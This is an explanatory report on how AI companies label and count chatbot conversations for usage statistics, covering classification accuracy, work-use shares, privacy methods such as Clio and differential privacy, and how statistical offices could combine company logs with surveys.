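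Microsoft picks one prompt at random from each conversation and gives the classifying model three others from the same conversation as context. It also classifies whole conversations, using a procedure from *Working with AI*, the 2025 Copilot study by Tomlinson and colleagues. The procedure separates what the user is trying to do from what the AI does. If a manager asks how to word a warning letter, the user's goal is to write a document and the AI's action is to give advice. The average conversation in *AI in the Enterprise* contained 1.68 user goals and 3.26 AI actions, so counting AI actions gives nearly twice the total.

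Google summarises and groups conversations before it labels them:

1. A classifier decides whether the conversation is for work, and sends it to one of two separate pipelines.
2. A model writes a short summary, which for work includes the likely professional task and any specialist tools, and the system discards the full text.
3. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, links summaries with similar numbers and merges them into clusters. ATLAS ended up with 550,407 clusters, or about 27 interactions in each.
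4. A model gives each cluster a title and description.
5. The model matches each cluster to an official classification, choosing a broad category and then a narrower one inside it.

The order of the options is random each time, because language models tend to favour options in certain positions. Iscenko and colleagues found that going down the official occupation hierarchy level by level worked badly, because each level added a chance of error. They replaced its upper levels with 34 groups of their own. Anthropic also clusters requests, and it asks Claude fixed questions about each transcript, such as whether the use is for work.

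Direct labelling is easier for outsiders to repeat, because they need only the prompt and some conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, for example, applied OpenAI's work prompt to public data. The weakness of direct labelling is that somebody has to write the categories in advance. Clustering can reveal uses that nobody thought of, but a wrong cluster label misplaces 27 interactions instead of one. Google also drops every cluster with fewer than ten users for privacy, so rare uses disappear.

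A 2026 study, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into OpenAI's topics, then used software to find topics without a preset list. The software found between 36 and 53 topics per country, which covered 91% to 95% of conversations, and uses particular to one country showed up in those topics rather than in OpenAI's. A statistical office outside the United States should probably use both methods before adopting a company's list.

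### Category lists

OpenAI sorts messages into 24 topics that it adapted from a list its own teams used. According to Deming's account in forklightning, the largest groups on average over the year or so to mid-2025 were practical guidance (28.3% of messages), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%). Writing's share fell from 34% to 24% during that time. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%. A *Harvard Business Review* article based on posts in online forums had instead named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI.

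Microsoft's list includes some categories from its product managers and others that software extracted from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Two categories, information inquiry and content refinement, account for almost 60% of prompts.

Anthropic recently added a list of more than 30 kinds of output, which it calls artifacts. Explanations are the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work make up about a sixth, even without counting the programming agent Claude Code.

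The companies classify the same request differently. If a user pastes in a report and asks for a better version, OpenAI records it as writing, Microsoft as content refinement and Anthropic as a document. Editing accounts for 10.6% of ChatGPT messages and almost a quarter of Copilot use, and these figures are reasonably comparable because both companies have a category for it. Editing can't be measured with Anthropic's list, which covers the result but not whether the user brought a draft.

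The companies use O*NET to classify work, but at different levels of detail. Google and Anthropic match conversations to its detailed tasks, while OpenAI and Microsoft use its 332 intermediate activities. Figures at the same level can still differ because of counting rules. Google finds that about 30% of occupations use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. Iscenko and colleagues compare this with 36% in Anthropic's first report and 49% when Anthropic combines several reports. Google counts a task only if at least 25 people used Gemini for it. Combining reports can only add tasks, so the 49% would be higher than the 36% even if nobody had changed how they use Claude.

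The companies differ most over delegation, the question of how much of the task the user hands over:

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asking for information, doing a task, or expressing feelings | 52% asking in July 2025 |
| Anthropic | Automation, where the user hands over a task with little input, against augmentation | 43% automation in its first report |
| Google | Whether the user tries to automate a task from start to finish | Under 10% of non-routine cognitive work |
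| Microsoft | How much of a work activity the AI could do, on a six-point scale, and whether it completed the task | Combined into a score for each occupation |

The automation shares of 43% for Claude and 10% for Gemini don't necessarily mean that Claude's users automate four times as much. Anthropic counts "translate this document" as automation because the user gives one instruction and takes the result, even though a translation is often one step in a longer piece of work. According to Deming, ChatGPT's users appear to delegate less than Claude's partly because Anthropic's measure of delegation covered only conversations that match a job task, while OpenAI's covers all messages, most of which are personal.

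### How often the labels are right

Google has published the most detailed test of its labels. Nobody knows the true category of a real conversation, so Iscenko and colleagues had Gemini invent 18,801 conversations from known categories, with typos, half-finished sentences and messy attachments, and ran them through the pipeline:

| Classification | Number of categories | Clusters labelled correctly |
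|---|---|---|
| Broad time-use activities | 17 | 73% |
| Detailed time-use activities | 456 | 24% |
| Major occupation groups | 23 | 72% |
| Occupations | 1,016 | 42% |
| O*NET tasks | 18,797 | 23% |

At the most detailed level, more than three-quarters of the labels are wrong. Most mistakes are between similar categories, such as management and business operations, and some don't matter much. For example, the time-use list has separate codes for building a nest box with one's own child and with a nephew, and few users mention which it is. People disagree about occupations too. Iscenko and colleagues cite a 1983 study in which workers and their employers gave different broad occupations for the same job 17% of the time, and different detailed ones 42% of the time.

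Because of these errors, Iscenko and colleagues prefer to report whether a task occurs at all rather than how often. This protects against some mistakes, but not all. If the software wrongly assigns some conversations about a common task to several similar tasks, each of those may reach 25 users and count as a task people use AI for.

The invented conversations are an imperfect test. Gemini both wrote and classified them, so its own phrasing may have made them easier for it to classify, although an invented request may also fit another category better than the one it was written for. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also had three colleagues classify 120 cluster summaries from each pipeline, and agreement with the software was substantial or better. But the three saw only summaries, so they could not tell whether a summary had omitted or distorted what the user wanted.

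The human raters used WildChat conversations for the label that separates work from everything else. OpenAI also checked its classification prompts on WildChat conversations, and Microsoft used WildChat to refine its own prompts. The common test set makes the companies' checks easier to compare, but it also means that nobody has shown how well the labels work on, for example, a Copilot request about a file that only the user's colleagues would understand.

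Google's work classifier labeled 93.7% of the invented conversations correctly in a test with equal numbers of work and non-work conversations. Work is a small part of what people use Gemini for, so even a small error rate can distort the measured share considerably. If 9 of every 100 conversations are really for work and the classifier is 93.7% accurate on both kinds, it finds 8.4 of the 9 and mislabels 5.7 of the other 91 as work. The measured share would then be 14%, the figure Google published, although the true share is 9%. If the classifier's only mistakes were work conversations that it missed, the true share would be 16%. Publishing the two error rates separately would show which case is closer, and every company could do this.

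### The share of use that is for work

The work share is the figure that most of these studies have in common:

| Product | Period | Share for work | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and AI Mode | April 2026 | 14% | Conversations |
| ChatGPT, individuals' accounts | Mid-2025 | 27% | Messages |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | Roughly 45% | Conversations |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | February 2026 | 82% to 89% | Conversations |

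The work share for Claude is an estimate. Anthropic puts personal use at around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. The rest is work and coursework, which can be separated using the shares of different outputs. Explanations account for 17% of all conversations, 9% of work conversations, 20% of coursework and 25% of personal ones. Documents and reports account for 15% of all conversations, 20% of work conversations, 21% of coursework and 6% of personal ones. The only mix that fits both sets of figures is about 44% work, 19% coursework and 37% personal. Because the published shares are rounded, the work figure could be off by ten points or a little more, but it would still be well above ChatGPT's and well below Copilot's.

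Most of the spread comes from who uses each product and why they have it. Employers normally provide Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the sample excludes schools and universities, so most of its use is probably for work. Claude attracts programmers, and Anthropic estimates that computing and mathematical occupations account for around 30% of Claude's use. Google's AI Mode is part of a search engine with over a billion monthly users, who use it for whatever they would have searched for anyway.

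Work's share of ChatGPT messages has fallen because other uses grew faster. In June 2024, messages were split about evenly between work and other uses. Over the next year, Deming writes, work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages eightfold. More than two thirds of the growth in personal use came from existing users. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work share continued to decline until December 2025, according to OpenAI's first Signals release.

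The ChatGPT work share is also lower because OpenAI's consumer data exclude company accounts, where nearly all messages are presumably for work. If those accounts added one message for every ten from individuals, the work share would rise from 27% to about 34%. When workers switch from personal to company accounts, their work messages leave the consumer data, so the work share in those data can fall even as more people use ChatGPT at work.

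Definitions of work also differ. Google counts a task as work only if it is done in the course of active employment, and excludes job hunting, interview practice, academic study and general upskilling. OpenAI's prompt uses the term "work/employment" and leaves the boundary to the model, so a covering letter could be classified as work or non-work. Anthropic describes job applications as work-related and has a separate label for coursework, introduced in its January report (Anthropic, 2026).

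Adding study to work gives a rough idea of how much these boundaries matter. Education makes up 20.7% of Google's conversations, bringing the combined total to about 35%. Tutoring and teaching averaged 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, bringing its total to about 37%, though some of those messages may already count as work and some homework is classified as writing. The gap between Gemini and ChatGPT may therefore largely reflect where each company draws the line between study and work, and how many students use each product. Claude's total is over 60%, so definitions cannot explain why it is so far above the other two.

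The same behaviour can produce different results depending on whether a company counts messages or conversations. Someone who has one work conversation of 20 messages and four personal ones of two messages each uses AI for work in 20% of conversations and 71% of messages. If work conversations tend to be longer than personal ones, counting conversations, as Google does, would put ChatGPT's work share below 27%.

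None of these percentages is a share of people. Iscenko and colleagues nevertheless apply the 14% to Google's user numbers to estimate that 135 to 260 million people a month use its AI for work. That would be right only if some users had nothing but work conversations, the rest had none, and all were equally active. If one in seven of every user's conversations were about work, the share of conversations would still be 14%, but every user would be using the AI for work.

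The definitions are the easiest part to test. A statistical office could take the prompts each company uses to identify work conversations, run them on the same few thousand conversations, and see how much the results differ. The four-country study comes close to this, because it applies both OpenAI's topics and Anthropic's split into work, coursework and personal use to the same donated conversations.

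### Users and customers the logs miss

Each company sees only its own customers. An accountant who uses Copilot at the office and ChatGPT at home therefore seems to use AI only for work in Microsoft's data and only for private purposes in OpenAI's, and neither company can tell that the two users are the same person.

The larger gap is in paid business use. Google doesn't keep the text of paid API requests, so ATLAS counts them by country but not by purpose. ATLAS also omits Google Workspace, which over 3 billion people use to write documents and emails, and Iscenko and colleagues warn that professional use may be under-represented. Microsoft's study covers the chat window but not the buttons inside Word or Outlook that summarise an email thread. Anthropic includes API requests only if they come to it directly, which presumably leaves out companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud.

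European use is harder to measure than American use. Google cannot classify API requests from the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland, and it notes that its figures therefore probably understate programming in rich countries. Microsoft excludes data held in the EU, so two of the four companies' data are the least useful to European statistical offices.

OpenAI has done the most to fill the gap in its own data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) warns that the consumer figures understate total use at work and in education, because they exclude company and education accounts and the coding agent Codex. The company now publishes separate figures for business customers. Chatterji and colleagues went further by linking messages to job titles and industries, since a task label doesn't show who is asking, as the managers in Anthropic's survey showed. Chatterji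 and colleagues found that marketing staff send more messages than executives, and that people early in their careers send many more than senior ones.

Their sample is narrow, though. They look at each organisation 26 weeks after it signed up, and the task labels begin on 30 October 2025, so the task figures describe organisations that joined between about May and September 2025. Job titles are missing for some users, and the records show each title at only one point in time. Microsoft also compares three industries, but it uses only 5 to 11 companies in each, all heavy users of Copilot, so its results are weak evidence about banks in general.

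In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, professional and scientific services lead in adopting Codex, arts and entertainment lead in adopting ChatGPT, and manufacturing uses ChatGPT most intensively. A statistical office's ranking of industries by AI use would therefore depend on which of these measures it chose.

### Agents that work for hours

The pipeline assumes a conversation in which a person asks, the AI answers, and the exchange records what the person wants, which is a poor fit for agents. Anthropic found that the median blog post written in chat or Cowork takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human instruction. The outputs look alike in the statistics because the requests are similar, but the Claude Code user has delegated far more of the work. When Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a five-point scale, Claude Code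 scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two thirds of the average difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks.

In the period Chatterji and colleagues studied, which ended in March 2026, ordinary ChatGPT use produced the overwhelming majority of business customers' output. By June, according to OpenAI, Codex produced 64% of their output tokens. The data come from different samples, so the change may have been somewhat less abrupt, but a classification built around chat now misses most of the output.

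The labels for agents describe how the work was done and leave out its purpose. OpenAI reports that coding and "system or agent operations" make up nearly 75% of agentic messages among its business customers, and that the second category accounts for 32% of recruiting staff's agentic messages. A recruiter presumably wants to fill a vacancy, but the label records only that an agent was opening files and running tools.

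Anthropic has changed its method in response, writing that "Chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI". Its latest report adds daily sampling, labels for outputs, separate results for different products, and a survey. The output labels help classify agents' work because a finished spreadsheet is recognisable however the agent made it, but they don't show whom it was for. Anthropic expects the requirements for accurate classification to keep changing as AI systems increasingly deal with each other.

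### What companies choose to publish

Companies decide which results to release and have commercial reasons to withhold some. Chatterji and colleagues used a random sample of OpenAI's publicly listed customers to avoid disclosing sensitive information about the company's business. The Signals map ranks countries by messages per person without giving the number of messages, so a government can see its country's rank change but cannot calculate how many messages its residents send.

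Companies also choose how to headline their results. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes AI as moving from something people ask to something they put to work. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something at work as outside it, but this comparison doesn't show change over time. In the year to July 2025, the share of asking in ChatGPT rose to 52% and the share of doing fell. Growth in images and video, which reached 7.8% of messages, does support the headline, because most of those messages are requests to produce something. The August release also added figures for individual countries, which statistical offices can use even if they disagree with the headline.

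Outside researchers can download OpenAI's Signals data and run the company's published prompts on other conversations, but they cannot draw a new sample of ChatGPT messages to check whether the shares come out the same.

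## Protecting privacy when conversations become statistics

Survey respondents decide what to tell an interviewer about subjects the questionnaire sets, while chatbot users type in whatever their problem involves. A woman who wants help replying to a hospital might paste in its letter, which includes her name, her diagnosis and her doctor's phone number. A man drafting a complaint about a colleague might describe the colleague, who never agreed to this and will probably never find out.

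*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) used a model to rate 5,000 conversations with Claude for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5. About 10% scored 1 or 2, meaning that they contained details pointing to an individual, a small group or a particular organisation. A request for a jingle that names the user's start-up scores 2. A request for an email inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio, scores 3, a passing score, because thousands of people could have written it.

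Deleting names and addresses doesn't fully protect people's privacy. *The StatCan Dialogue Dataset* (2023) contains conversations from Statistics Canada's live chat, where people ask for help finding data tables. Software had removed personal information, but the researchers still saw some chance that somebody could reconstruct a user's profile, so anyone who wants the data must register and accept terms of use. Conversations about debts or a divorce give a stranger far more personal detail for building a profile than requests for data tables do.

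### What statistical offices promise

Statistical offices generally promise to keep individual answers confidential, to use them only for statistics, and to check tables before release so that no reader can work out one person's answer. The limit on use normally means that a tax inspector can't look up what a firm told the statistical office about its turnover. Without this limit, many firms would lie or refuse to answer.

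A table without names can still reveal what one person did. Suppose a table shows that 57 nurses in a district asked a chatbot about their own health, and that 56 of them are women. If the district has only one male nurse, his colleagues can tell that he was one of them. Deleting the figure for men doesn't help, because readers can subtract 56 from 57. The office publishing the table has to delete the figure for women too, merge the district with its neighbour, or alter the numbers slightly.

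*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) applies the last approach to the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a US count of jobs and pay by county and industry. It generates artificial figures for individual establishments from totals that already contain noise. The unusually large errors occur in groups with few employees, where an accurate figure would reveal the most, especially if the group is a single establishment.

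### From a conversation to a table

AI companies start by removing identifiers. Iscenko and colleagues describe filters at Google that delete contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information before any other processing. Google then replaces its internal identifiers with random ones, so that nobody can link an interaction to other logs. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes a procedure in which a language model strips personal details from each message and software detaches the message from the account. Filters are better at catching phone numbers than a sentence such as "I'm the only vet in the village", which identifies the writer to people nearby without giving a name or number.

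Next, a model summarises or labels the text so that employees don't have to read it, and Google discards the full text after this step. People still have to read some conversations to check the model's work. Tamkin and colleagues had raters compare 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries, and 96% of the summaries were accurate. Half of those conversations came from users whose last message had been flagged by safety software as possibly harmful. OpenAI avoided reading its own users' messages by testing its labels on WildChat, whose users had agreed to share their conversations for research.

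The company then drops small groups. Google's minimum group size is 10 users. *AI in the Enterprise* required at least five users from five customer organisations. Microsoft's privacy and compliance staff also reviewed the figures before they left the secure environment. Counting organisations as well as users suits workplace data because five colleagues asking about the same merger could reveal their employer's plans. A minimum group size hides who is in a group but not what its members have in common, so a reader who knows that a neighbour is one of ten people in a group about bankruptcy can still infer that he asked about it.

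Some analyses also need data that the AI company doesn't have, such as users' jobs. OpenAI's 2025 study did its demographic analysis in a data clean room, a secure environment that holds the records and releases only aggregates. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, researchers could run only pre-approved queries, which returned results for groups of at least 100 users.

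Even a total for a group of 100 can reveal one person's data if researchers can run two similar queries. Suppose one query returns the number of work messages from all 101 employees of a firm, and another returns the number from the 100 who joined before March. Subtracting the second from the first gives the newest employee's total. Approving queries in advance should catch an obvious pair like this but may miss subtler combinations. *HasTEE* (2023), which builds a small clean room as a programming example, therefore adds random noise to the results.

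### Clio and its successors

Much of this procedure goes back to Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024. Clio summarises conversations, groups similar summaries, and drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group. The instructions for summarising conversations and for describing groups both tell the model to leave out private information, and an auditing model removes any group whose description still contains some.

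In the test of 5,000 conversations, the share with private details fell from about 10% in the raw text to about 1.5% in the summaries. The auditing model found no private details in the group descriptions, which are all that analysts normally see. That is encouraging, but the test was small. If each group holds about 100 conversations, as Tamkin and colleagues assume when estimating Clio's running costs, the test would have produced only about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

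Claude models also did the summarising and auditing, so a kind of detail that Claude doesn't recognise as private could pass every check. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages may be correlated. They tested the auditing model on 1,237 examples, about half of them with invented private details added, and it was right 98% of the time. Its 2% error rate is too high to measure a leak rate of 1.5% with any precision.

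Anthropic later extended the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (2025), which used Clio to match conversations to O*NET tasks, then repeated the analysis using only the groups of conversations. The shares for broad occupational categories were similar in both analyses. A company could therefore give a statistical office only the group descriptions and sizes, and the office could still estimate broad totals.

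The original Clio deliberately left out analysis by geography, and the published results excluded business customers. Anthropic's later reports cover countries, US states and requests through its programming interface. These additions make the data more useful but produce smaller groups, which are harder to protect. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from reports like Clio's.

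### Differential privacy

Clio's designers considered formal guarantees and found them difficult to apply to free text. The best-known guarantee is differential privacy. It applies to a procedure M that turns data into published results and includes some randomness, such as added noise. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results E:

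Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can make any published result only slightly more or less likely. Epsilon (ε) limits the size of this change, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. If δ is zero, publishing the results can raise that estimate to at most 52% with ε = 0.1, 73% with ε = 1, and 88% with ε = 2. These limits hold whatever else the attacker knows, unlike the protection from a minimum group size.

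The usual way to protect a count is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. If each user appears in only one category, removing a user changes one count by 1, and the distribution needs a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 1, 95% of the random numbers fall within 3 of zero. A true count of 12 will then usually appear as a number between 9 and 15, an error of up to 25%, and a true count of 1,200 as a number between 1,197 and 1,203, an error of up to 0.25%. The noise is the same size for both because one person changes either count by the same amount.

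Users who appear in many categories need more noise. If a woman's conversations fall into 20 categories, removing her changes 20 counts, and an attacker can combine them all. To give her the same protection, the scale has to rise to 20/ε:

| Maximum categories per user | Noise in 95% of cases | True count of 12 | True count of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 3 either way | 9 to 15 | 1,197 to 1,203 |
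| 5 | Up to 15 either way | −3 to 27 | 1,185 to 1,215 |
| 20 | Up to 60 either way | −48 to 72 | 1,140 to 1,260 |

With 20 categories per user, the noise makes the small count meaningless but leaves the large one accurate to within 5%. A statistical office could avoid most of this noise by counting only one use per person, chosen at random. The figures would then describe users rather than uses, as with a survey question about the most recent use.

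OpenAI applies differential privacy to its Signals data. The technical notes for the first release set ε at 2. One message can count in up to 21 tables, such as those by topic, age group and country, and has a weight of up to 1.5. OpenAI uses normally distributed noise, which only has to grow with the square root of the number of tables. The noise is proportional to √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.9, so it has to be about 4.6 times as large as it would be if each message counted in one table. OpenAI can then reduce it somewhat, because the figures come from a sample and an attacker doesn't know which messages are in it.

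This guarantee covers a single message rather than a person, and someone who writes to ChatGPT about an illness every day has many messages to protect. Sampling protects her more than the formal guarantee does. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a monthly sample of 100,000 contains about one message in 750,000, so a user who sends 300 messages a month has roughly a 1 in 2,500 chance that at least one is included. On its methodology page, OpenAI nevertheless describes the protection as covering "any single individual (or small group)", which is a broader claim than the one in the technical notes.

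### Urania and the cost in quality

Adding noise to counts in fixed categories is fairly simple. It is harder to protect a system like Clio, in which the categories emerge from the conversations and a model describes them in words. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a study by Google researchers, built such a system with a formal guarantee. It works in four steps:

1. Software turns each conversation into numbers, much as in Google's ATLAS study. A differentially private algorithm chooses the centres of the groups, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
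2. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that fall below a threshold.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts.
4. A model writes a description of the group from its most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation.

The last step prevents a name that the filters missed from appearing in a description. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of requests for images, lists Urania among its methods and emphasises that Urania's protection doesn't depend on a model redacting perfectly.

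Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. The total ε here is the sum of the amounts for choosing the centres, counting the keywords, estimating group sizes and building the keyword list:

| Setting | Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
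| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at very low privacy to 300 at high privacy. Even the "high privacy" guarantee is fairly weak, because with ε = 5, adding or removing one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely.

Liu and colleagues also report that a language model preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because they were shorter and more focused. This result gives little reassurance about using the summaries for statistics, because the model judged how well each one described a particular conversation, not whether the whole set covered every topic. Both kinds also scored below 1.4 on a five-point scale when the model rated them separately.

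Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private clustering, which placed many centres where there were no conversations. A statistical office with a fixed classification can skip that step and add noise only to its counts, so its losses should be much smaller. But the office would also want to combine categories, for example to see how many teachers use AI for study. *SHIP* (2026), a later system compared against Urania, points out that earlier work mostly publishes each attribute separately. Separate publication would give totals by sector and by purpose, but not how purposes differ between sectors.

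### Small countries, small occupations and rare uses

Minimum group sizes and noise both remove the smallest categories first. OpenAI merges rare work activities into an "Other" category, and its Signals page leaves out countries with too little data. A country that sends one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages contributes about ten to a monthly sample of 100,000, too few even for a simple breakdown by topic.

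Small occupations run into the same problem. If a country has 3,000 opticians, 40% of them use AI at work, and a fifth of those use one company's chatbot, the company has 240 opticians among its users. With a minimum group size of 100, it can publish a figure for all of them together. If it splits them into three equal age groups, each has 80 people, and it can't publish a figure for any of the groups.

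Leaving out rare uses also distorts the remaining figures. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot, and 8,000 of them fall into 1,000 rare categories of eight people each. If a company drops those categories and calculates shares from the other 92,000 people, every published share is about 9% too high. The company could avoid this by publishing the total number of people dropped, which is too large to identify anyone. Statistical offices should require this before using company figures.

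An office can recover some of the detail by publishing less often. If the small country has ten messages a month, yearly figures would cover 120, which may allow a rough breakdown by broad topic, though it will arrive later. Merging small occupations with similar ones also works if the combined category is still meaningful to the people who use the figures.

None of these techniques stops people from drawing conclusions about a whole group, a problem Tamkin and colleagues discuss as group privacy. If the figures show that nurses in one region often ask about burnout, an employer may suspect any nurse who applies from there, including one who has never used a chatbot. Adding noise doesn't prevent this, because a pattern shared by thousands of people remains visible. To prevent this kind of harm, people have to judge which tables to publish.

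### Counting people who never agreed

Most people who ask chatbots for help have never considered that their questions might become statistics. Apart from the risk of a leak, someone may reasonably mind a company analysing a conversation about her marriage, even if nobody reads it and no figure reveals anything about her.

Companies reply that their terms allow it. Anthropic's privacy policy permits the analysis of aggregated and anonymised interactions. Tamkin and colleagues argue that describing Clio openly is better than building it in secret, and that the public benefits from knowing how people use AI, even when publishing the figures helps Anthropic's competitors. Microsoft's own ethics review board approved the company's study, *Working with AI*. These are reasons to think the research is responsible, but they don't amount to consent. Few users read a privacy policy, and the colleague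 in the complaint letter never accepted one.

OpenAI gives users somewhat more control, because it excludes deleted conversations and people who have opted out of training from its data. But users who object only to being counted have to opt out of training or delete their conversations.

Statisticians reply instead that official statistics have never relied entirely on consent. In many countries, statistical offices compile figures from tax and benefit records without asking each person, and some surveys are compulsory. One reason is that voluntary data can mislead. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users opt out, and half of their messages are for work, compared with a quarter of other users' messages. If everyone sends the same number of messages, the true share for work is 30%, but the published share, which leaves out those users, is 25%.

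This argument is stronger for a statistical office than for a company, because the office may use the data only for statistics. Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules, and for this it turns off the minimum group sizes and the auditing and lets authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. In one case, staff found and banned a network of accounts producing spam. This use is sensible, and Tamkin and colleagues are open about it, but a statistical office that did the same with survey answers would be breaking its promise.

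Protections on published figures do not cover the original conversations. When the New York Times demanded user conversations in a lawsuit, OpenAI warned that it might have to hand them over to the newspaper's lawyers and paid consultants. Civil liberties experts whom Anthropic consulted about Clio also raised concerns about government access to such data.

A statistical office can answer much of the objection by never receiving the conversations, even if it can legally demand company data. The company would assign the codes, add the noise and send only counts. The law would ban using the codes to investigate individual users. Users would need a separate way to opt out of statistics, and the office would have to publish how many did so. Nobody can ask the colleague in the complaint letter for permission, so the company should at least delete its working copy of the text as soon as it has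 assigned the codes.

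## Turning surveys and company data into a national estimate

A statistical office can learn from surveys how many people use AI and who they are. AI companies' logs contain the requests people make, but each company sees only its own customers and seldom knows their occupations. To estimate what a whole country uses AI for, the office has to combine the number and kind of users from the surveys with the details of use from the logs. It can do this only if categories such as "paid work" and "writing" mean the same thing in both.

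### Agreeing on what to count

The companies' published figures can't be added together as they stand because they are measured differently. OpenAI counts messages and Google counts conversations. Google leaves job applications out of work, while Anthropic includes them. The office would have to write one specification for all the companies, covering the unit, the period, the minimum age, the categories and the instructions for the language model that does the labelling. Each company would run it on its own logs, apply the usual privacy protections, and hand over counts rather than percentages, which can't be combined without totals.

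The office could also have each company's software classify the same few thousand conversations, already coded by people. This would show how often the software puts a conversation in a category where it doesn't belong and how often it misses one that does. The office could then correct the totals with the formula statisticians use for misreporting in surveys.

The Technology Policy Institute's *Measuring AI Intensity by Occupation* compares each occupation's share of American Claude use in August 2025 with its share of jobs in government employment counts. Writers' share of Claude use is 12 times their share of jobs, while the ratio is 0.7 for lawyers, 5.5 for university and college teachers, and 0.3 for schoolteachers. The institute treats these as differences in adoption, but Anthropic's data count tasks and the employment figures count people, so a lawyer who asks for help with a paragraph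 may well be counted as a writer. Until companies know their users' jobs, combining usage logs with official figures will work better for purpose and activity than for occupation.

### Adding up three services

Suppose a country of 250 million adults has three chatbots:

| Service | Users | Messages per user per week | Share for work | All messages per week | Work messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
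| A | 100 million | 20 | 30% | 2,000 million | 600 million |
| B | 10 million | 100 | 80% | 1,000 million | 800 million |
| C | 50 million | 10 | 15% | 500 million | 75 million |
| Total | 160 million | | | 3,500 million | 1,475 million |

Work makes up 1,475 ÷ 3,500, or 42%, of all messages. If the office instead averages the three work shares, weighted by users, it gets (100 × 30% + 10 × 80% + 50 × 15%) ÷ 160, or 28%. The two figures differ mostly because B has 6% of the users but 54% of the work messages.

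The 42% is the share of total chatbot traffic that is for work, which is useful for estimating the demand for workplace AI. The 28% is the work share for the average user, counting a person who sends ten messages a week as much as one who sends a hundred. It is only approximate, because it assumes that light and heavy users of the same service have the same mix of purposes.

Neither figure is the share of people who use AI for work, which a labour ministry should take from a survey.

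Taking the plain average of 30%, 80% and 15% is the wrong method, although it also gives 42% here. If B had half as many users, work would fall to 36% of messages, but the plain average would still be 42%.

### People who use several services

The 160 million users are accounts, and many belong to the same people. The logs can't reveal this, but a survey can ask respondents which services they used in the past month. Suppose the answers show that all of B's users also use A, that 30 million of C's users do too, and that nobody uses both B and C:

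| Services used | People | Messages per week each | Share for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 60 million | 20 | 30% |
| A and B | 10 million | 120 | 72% |
| A and C | 30 million | 30 | 25% |
| C only | 20 million | 10 | 15% |

Adjusting for overlap between services gives 120 million users, or 48% of adults, rather than the 64% obtained by counting accounts. The average user sends 29 messages a week instead of 22, and the average user's work share rises from 28% to 30%. Work's share of all messages stays at 42%, because each message is sent on only one service, however many its sender uses. An office without data on overlap can still publish this figure.

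The table assumes that people with two services use each one the way its other customers do. This is doubtful, because someone who pays for B for her job has probably moved her work questions there from A. The survey should therefore ask, at least in some years, what people use each service for.

Company accounts create another overlap, since one worker may have both a personal account and an employer's account with the same provider. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* proposes three short monthly questions for the Current Population Survey, which covers roughly 60,000 households. They would ask workers whether they use generative AI in their jobs, how often, and whether their employer supplied it. The third question would help separate the two kinds of account.

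### Weighting and stating uncertainty

A company's sample can differ from its actual users, for instance by leaving out people who have opted out of training. Suppose work is 20% of messages from A's users under 30 and 40% of messages from older users, and the sample is split evenly between the two groups, which gives the 30% in the table. If the survey shows that only 40% of A's users are under 30, and users in both groups send the same number of messages on average, the office can reweight the sample to get 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%. Weighting by age corrects only for differences associated with age. If people who opt out use AI more for work than others of the same age, the figure will still be too low.

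The office then averages over all adults, counting non-users as zero. The 3,500 million messages come to 14 a week per adult, about six of them for work.

Sampling error in the logs hardly matters. With a million messages, a share of 42% has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. The survey is less precise. If 5,000 adults answer, the estimate of 10 million people who use both A and B has a margin of error of about 1.4 million.

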